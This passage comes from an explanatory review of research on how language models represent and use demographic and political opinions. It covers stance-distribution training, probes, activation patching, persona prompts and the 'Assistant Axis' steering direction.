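A smaller η makes the penalty stronger. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.5 gave the favoured view 99.3% at strength 10. With a 50/50 target and η = 1, α is 10/11 and the favoured view gets 61%, rising to only 62% at unlimited strength. With η = 4, the limit is 88%. The target changes only how often each view appears, so the reward still determines which answers within a view become more likely.

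The practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, uses one language model to identify prompts that involve the chosen dimension and rate the stance of each answer. It then compares the overall distribution of stances across those prompts with the target. A model could therefore meet a half-and-half target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. The researchers consider this more natural than varying the answer to the same question, but everyone who asks a particular question might see only one side.

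Two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested the method. The first rewarded competitive achievement and set a target for power distance. The default probability of competitive achievement rose from 43% to 97%, and the distance from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24, where 0 is a perfect match. The second rewarded indulgence and set a target for individualism. The default probability of indulgence rose from 82% to 91%, and the distance from the target fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Both runs moved the mix of views toward the target, but neither reached it.

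The same language model supplied the training signal and the final ratings, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's way of judging answers. The researchers leave to future work whether the method preserves steerability. A model could express both views in the right proportions and still ignore a user who asks for only one of them.

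## Evidence from inside the model

When a model can't answer as a conservative, or gets conservatives' views wrong, its answers alone don't show why. It may have learned too little about the group, or it may have the information but not use it. Asking in another way doesn't always reveal the reason, because the results can conflict, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared the percentages a model wrote with the probabilities it assigned to answer letters. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the calculations between the prompt and the answer, and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

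### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token and its context as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each layer contains 32 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head produces 128 numbers per token.

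A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to predict something outside the model. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to write as various US lawmakers and fitted probes to the attention-head activations. The probes predicted each lawmaker's score on a standard liberal–conservative scale.

*Representational similarity analysis* compares two tables of distances. For example, one table might show how much each pair of groups differs in its survey answers, and the other how much the model's activations differ between prompts that mention each group. If both tables place young and old Democrats close together and far from old Republicans, the tables match.

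*Activation patching* copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. A researcher might ask for a young Democrat's answer but insert activations from a prompt about an old Republican. If the answer moves towards an old Republican's, the copied activations influence the model's answer. A related method, *steering*, pushes activations in a chosen direction. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* steers a model along directions that predict lawmakers' ideology and tests whether this changes its behaviour on political tasks.

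Probes and similarity analysis show what information is present. Only patching and steering test whether it affects the answer.

### A map of 169 groups

Fathin Difa Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied all three of the main methods to Mistral-7B, using the base model. The 169 groups each combined two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every two groups with the same kinds of traits, Robbani calculated the average Wasserstein distance between their answers to as many as 300 Pew questions. The model's distances came from prompts that stated only a group's traits. The match between the two is

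ρ = rank correlation of *D*(survey) and *D*(model) over all such pairs of groups.

Suppose the distances between three groups are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 in the survey and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 in the model. The scales differ, but the order is the same, so ρ is 1.

Robbani calculated this match at 1,089 places in the model, and it was usually best at individual attention heads. The table shows the match for the best heads, along with a measure, explained below, of how much the group's identity affects the model's answers.

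| Traits combined | Match with survey distances | Effect of identity, base model | Effect of identity, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 1.2% | 2.9% |

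In a search of 1,024 heads, some will match well by luck. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head could still reach 0.34 to 0.46. With the real labels, the best heads scored higher than that for all six combinations of traits. The matches in the table are also more conservative, because Robbani chose each head using some of the prompts or groups and scored it on the others.

A second worry is that the model may only be tracking similar words. Levels of education and income have a natural order, so their labels could produce sensible distances without any knowledge of opinions. Robbani measured how similar the labels were with a separate text model and removed the influence of that similarity. For one head that consistently did well, the match for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The match remained between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of the six combinations, so the wording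 of the labels explains only part of the result.

The exception was the combination of race and religion, whose match after this correction was 0.23, which could be chance (p = 0.056). The best head scored 0.45 with one prompt wording and only 0.16 with another. The other five combinations also passed the test for chance matches in Qwen3-8B-Base and two related models trained to simulate people, but race and religion failed in all three. A lack of knowledge may well contribute to poor simulated answers for groups defined by both race and religion.

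Even a perfect match would leave out direction, because it compares only distances. A map and its mirror image show the same distances between cities. Similarly, a model could represent Democrats and Republicans as far apart on guns without any information about which party wants stricter laws.

### How little the answers use it

To test whether the model uses this information, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, such as a young Democrat with an old Republican. On average, this moved the predicted answers only 0.004 closer to the new group's real answers, which is under 2% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 percentage points, but the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7.

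The percentages in the table come from a different set of questions, on which the average effect was 3.2% for the base model and 3.9% for the post-trained one. Post-training made the small movements more likely to be in the right direction, but it raised the total error from 0.37 to 0.66.

Robbani read all these answers from the probabilities of option letters and cautions that free-text answers could differ. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small models' letter probabilities can depend more on the letter than on the answer beside it. If the prediction depends mostly on a preference for the letter A, changing the person in the prompt can't change it much. The tiny effect may therefore partly reflect the answer format.

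Patching gave less uniform results. Replacing the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 clearly moved the answers in the right direction for only one combination, race and ideology (p = 0.002), where it produced 42% of the change that replacing the whole identity did. Yet the internal distances for race and ideology matched the survey relatively poorly, and the same patch had no clear effect for education and income, one of the best-matched combinations.

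Patching a single head was worse. The head that consistently matched the survey well never produced a significant shift in the right direction when patched alone. For race and religion, patching it moved answers away from the truth in all 12 pairs of groups, so a head that matches the survey well isn't necessarily a good place to intervene.

A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one because a model may store the same information in several layers, and replacing one copy would leave the others in place. Robbani patched two layers together for age and party, which made little difference, but did not try this for education and income. The patching results also come from Mistral-7B alone.

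### What a probe learns from the survey

Robbani also fitted a probe to that head's 128 activations to predict how each group answered each question. The probe's predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers. A simple comparison shows that much of this gain could come from something other than information that is in the model but missing from its answers.

Robbani trained the probe on the real answers that all the other groups of Americans gave to the same questions, then tested it on a new group. A baseline that ignored the group and predicted the average of the other groups' answers did much better than the probe. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's own answers, 0.211 for the probe and 0.133 for the baseline. The probe may have learned mostly which answers are popular.

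If the single-head probe had learned much about the groups, it should at least have ranked them correctly on individual questions, for instance from most in favour of a gun law to most against it. Its rankings had a correlation of between −0.05 and 0.07 with the real ones, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. A perfect prediction would have reached at least 0.81 despite sampling error in the survey.

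These results are consistent with the earlier match, which averages over hundreds of questions. A small tendency in the right direction can add up over that many questions even if it is useless for any one of them. The prompts also differ, and the match weakens for five of the six combinations once a prompt includes an opinion question, falling from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income.

Jahanparast, Hong and Chang reach a more optimistic conclusion in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, which probed models' activations for the opinions of 22 demographic groups on a wide range of topics. The probes' predictions were 52% to 66% closer to people's answers than the models' outputs were. Probing was competitive with fine-tuning the models on survey data and took nearly 300 times less computing.

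Knowledge of opinions appeared quickly in the middle layers, and the gap between that knowledge and the model's answers arose at the *unembedding*, the final step that turns activations into a score for each possible next token. If this is right, a model can carry useful information about a group almost to the end of its calculation and still give the wrong probabilities to A, B, C and D. This would help explain why written percentages, which take many tokens to produce, are often more accurate than letter probabilities.

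Robbani points out, however, that these probes compare the predictions for each group only with that group's own answers. A prediction can come closer to what Hindus think because it captures what Americans in general think. The better a guess that ignored the group would do on the same questions, the less of the 52% to 66% reflects knowledge about particular groups.

Jahanparast and colleagues have separate evidence that information about groups can affect answers. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features in the attention heads responded selectively to particular groups, and changing them moved the model's answers closer to or further from those groups' answers. The features can therefore influence the output, but this result doesn't show how much they do so when a user just types "answer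 as a Protestant", the kind of ordinary prompt that produced Robbani's small effects.

### What changes when a model adopts a viewpoint

A persona prompt might change only a model's final choice of words, or it might change how the model relates concepts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this with prompts such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican." They recorded the activations for 9,493 common words in eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They built 33 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from the average difference in activations between the words in ten pairs of opposites.

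In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, a word's place on the liberal–conservative scale was almost uncorrelated with its place on the good–bad scale (0.02). Words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" with the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as were words closer to "conservative" with the conservative persona (0.79).

Other changes went beyond favoring the persona's own side. The conservative persona brought "hard" closer to "good" and "strong", while the liberal persona brought "collective" closer to those same words. The differences between the two personas were similar in all eight models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

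To check these changes against real political language, the researchers trained simple word models on liberal or conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between those models resembled the differences between the personas (average correlation 0.64). So a one-sentence prompt brings out associations that occur in partisan writing but that the language model doesn't show by default. This is good evidence that the model has some knowledge of both sides. But journalists, podcasters and campaigns are not typical voters, so a persona could match their language closely and still misrepresent what most conservatives think.

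The changed associations also helped predict the model's behaviour. The researchers steered the model along one scale, such as soft–hard, and measured how its ratings of words changed on another, such as good–bad. Each persona's own associations predicted these side effects better than the other persona's did. For the liberal persona, the correlation was 0.59 using its own associations and 0.44 using the conservative persona's; for the conservative persona, it was 0.74 using its own and 0.57 using the liberal persona's.

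Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether probes can find a judgement of truth that stays the same whatever role the model plays. They trained three kinds of probe on uncontroversial statements, such as facts about films, while the model had no persona. The probes distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% to 99% accuracy. They then applied the same probes to disputed claims about subjects such as climate change and election integrity.

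Without a persona, one of the probes gave the typical liberal claim an 86% probability of being true. This rose to 98% with the liberal persona and fell well below 50% with the conservative one. The probability that the typical conservative position was morally acceptable also shifted, ranging across probes from 3% to 21% with the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% with the conservative one.

A truth probe therefore can't show what a model "really" thinks apart from the role it is playing, because the probe's reading changes with the role. The reading may also reflect the answer the model is about to give, since the probe reads the last token before the reply. Even with the conservative persona, the probes still rated many conservative factual claims as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change.

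The results also show why no single internal measure can establish that a model's default worldview is neutral. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, even though its internal liberal–conservative and good–bad scales were almost unrelated.

### The default persona as a direction

If a default answer comes from one character among many, as Marks and colleagues propose, that character might have its own place among a model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference:

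axis = average for default answers − average over the roles.

This direction was close to the main way the roles differed. Reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were near the opposite end.

Steering models along the direction changed their behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. More extreme steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, so moving away from the default doesn't simply make a model better at playing any role.

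Part of the default seems to predate post-training. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as having a religious or spiritual purpose. This suggests that post-training builds the Assistant partly from human characters the base model already knows. The result might also help explain why post-trained models reject spiritual claims about the world more often than people do, but nobody has tested that link.

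The default also shifts during conversations. Models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when simulated users asked for help with code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77). These shifts may be why Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that long, open-ended conversations changed models' descriptions of the world while most job titles did not.

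To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If a reply's position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 units of the axis. If the position is already above 5, it changes nothing. Applying the formula to Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts assigned a malicious role, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

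None of those tests included writing a speech from an unfamiliar political position, so any harm to the model's ability to voice such a position is unknown. In the paper's examples, steering towards the Assistant made a model playing an eco-extremist recommend boycotts instead of sabotage. That change is welcome, but the same steering could also soften a legitimate speech for a minority view.

The axis locates the character behind the default answers but doesn't show that character's opinions. Lu and colleagues did not measure political or cultural views. They also think a single straight direction probably leaves out part of what makes up the Assistant.

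### What would make a probe convincing

Probe results have misled researchers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for reading beliefs from activations and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. A convincing test of a probe for opinions should use groups and questions that were held out of its training, so that it can't succeed by learning the popular answers. The probe should also beat a baseline that ignores the group.

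Election results offer one outside check because they don't depend on a survey's wording. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from models' activations with forecasts from their answers for six national elections, using seven models and more than 24 million combinations of settings. It found that the forecasts from activations were sometimes, but not always, better.

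Failing to find information inside a model doesn't prove that it is absent. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of credit decisions, reports that sparse autoencoders revealed no features for an applicant's race, yet steering showed that racial information affected the decisions. The information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

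Most of this research uses open models that are far smaller than the leading ones. Robbani's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Kozlowski's and Lu's studies have 70 billion. Lu and colleagues also left out models trained to reason and switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers has more chances to use the information it stores about a group, so the gap between stored and used information could be smaller. Outsiders can't check this for closed models, because developers don't normally give them access to activations.

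Dierking and colleagues trained Llama models towards one side, and these models failed the recognition test but could often still write prose for the other side. They would be a good case to examine. If a probe that worked on new questions could still tell the two opposing principles apart, and patching in activations from the original model restored the right choice, the training would have mainly blocked the use of that knowledge. If the probe failed too, that would make it more likely that the models had lost the knowledge, though a different probe might still find it.
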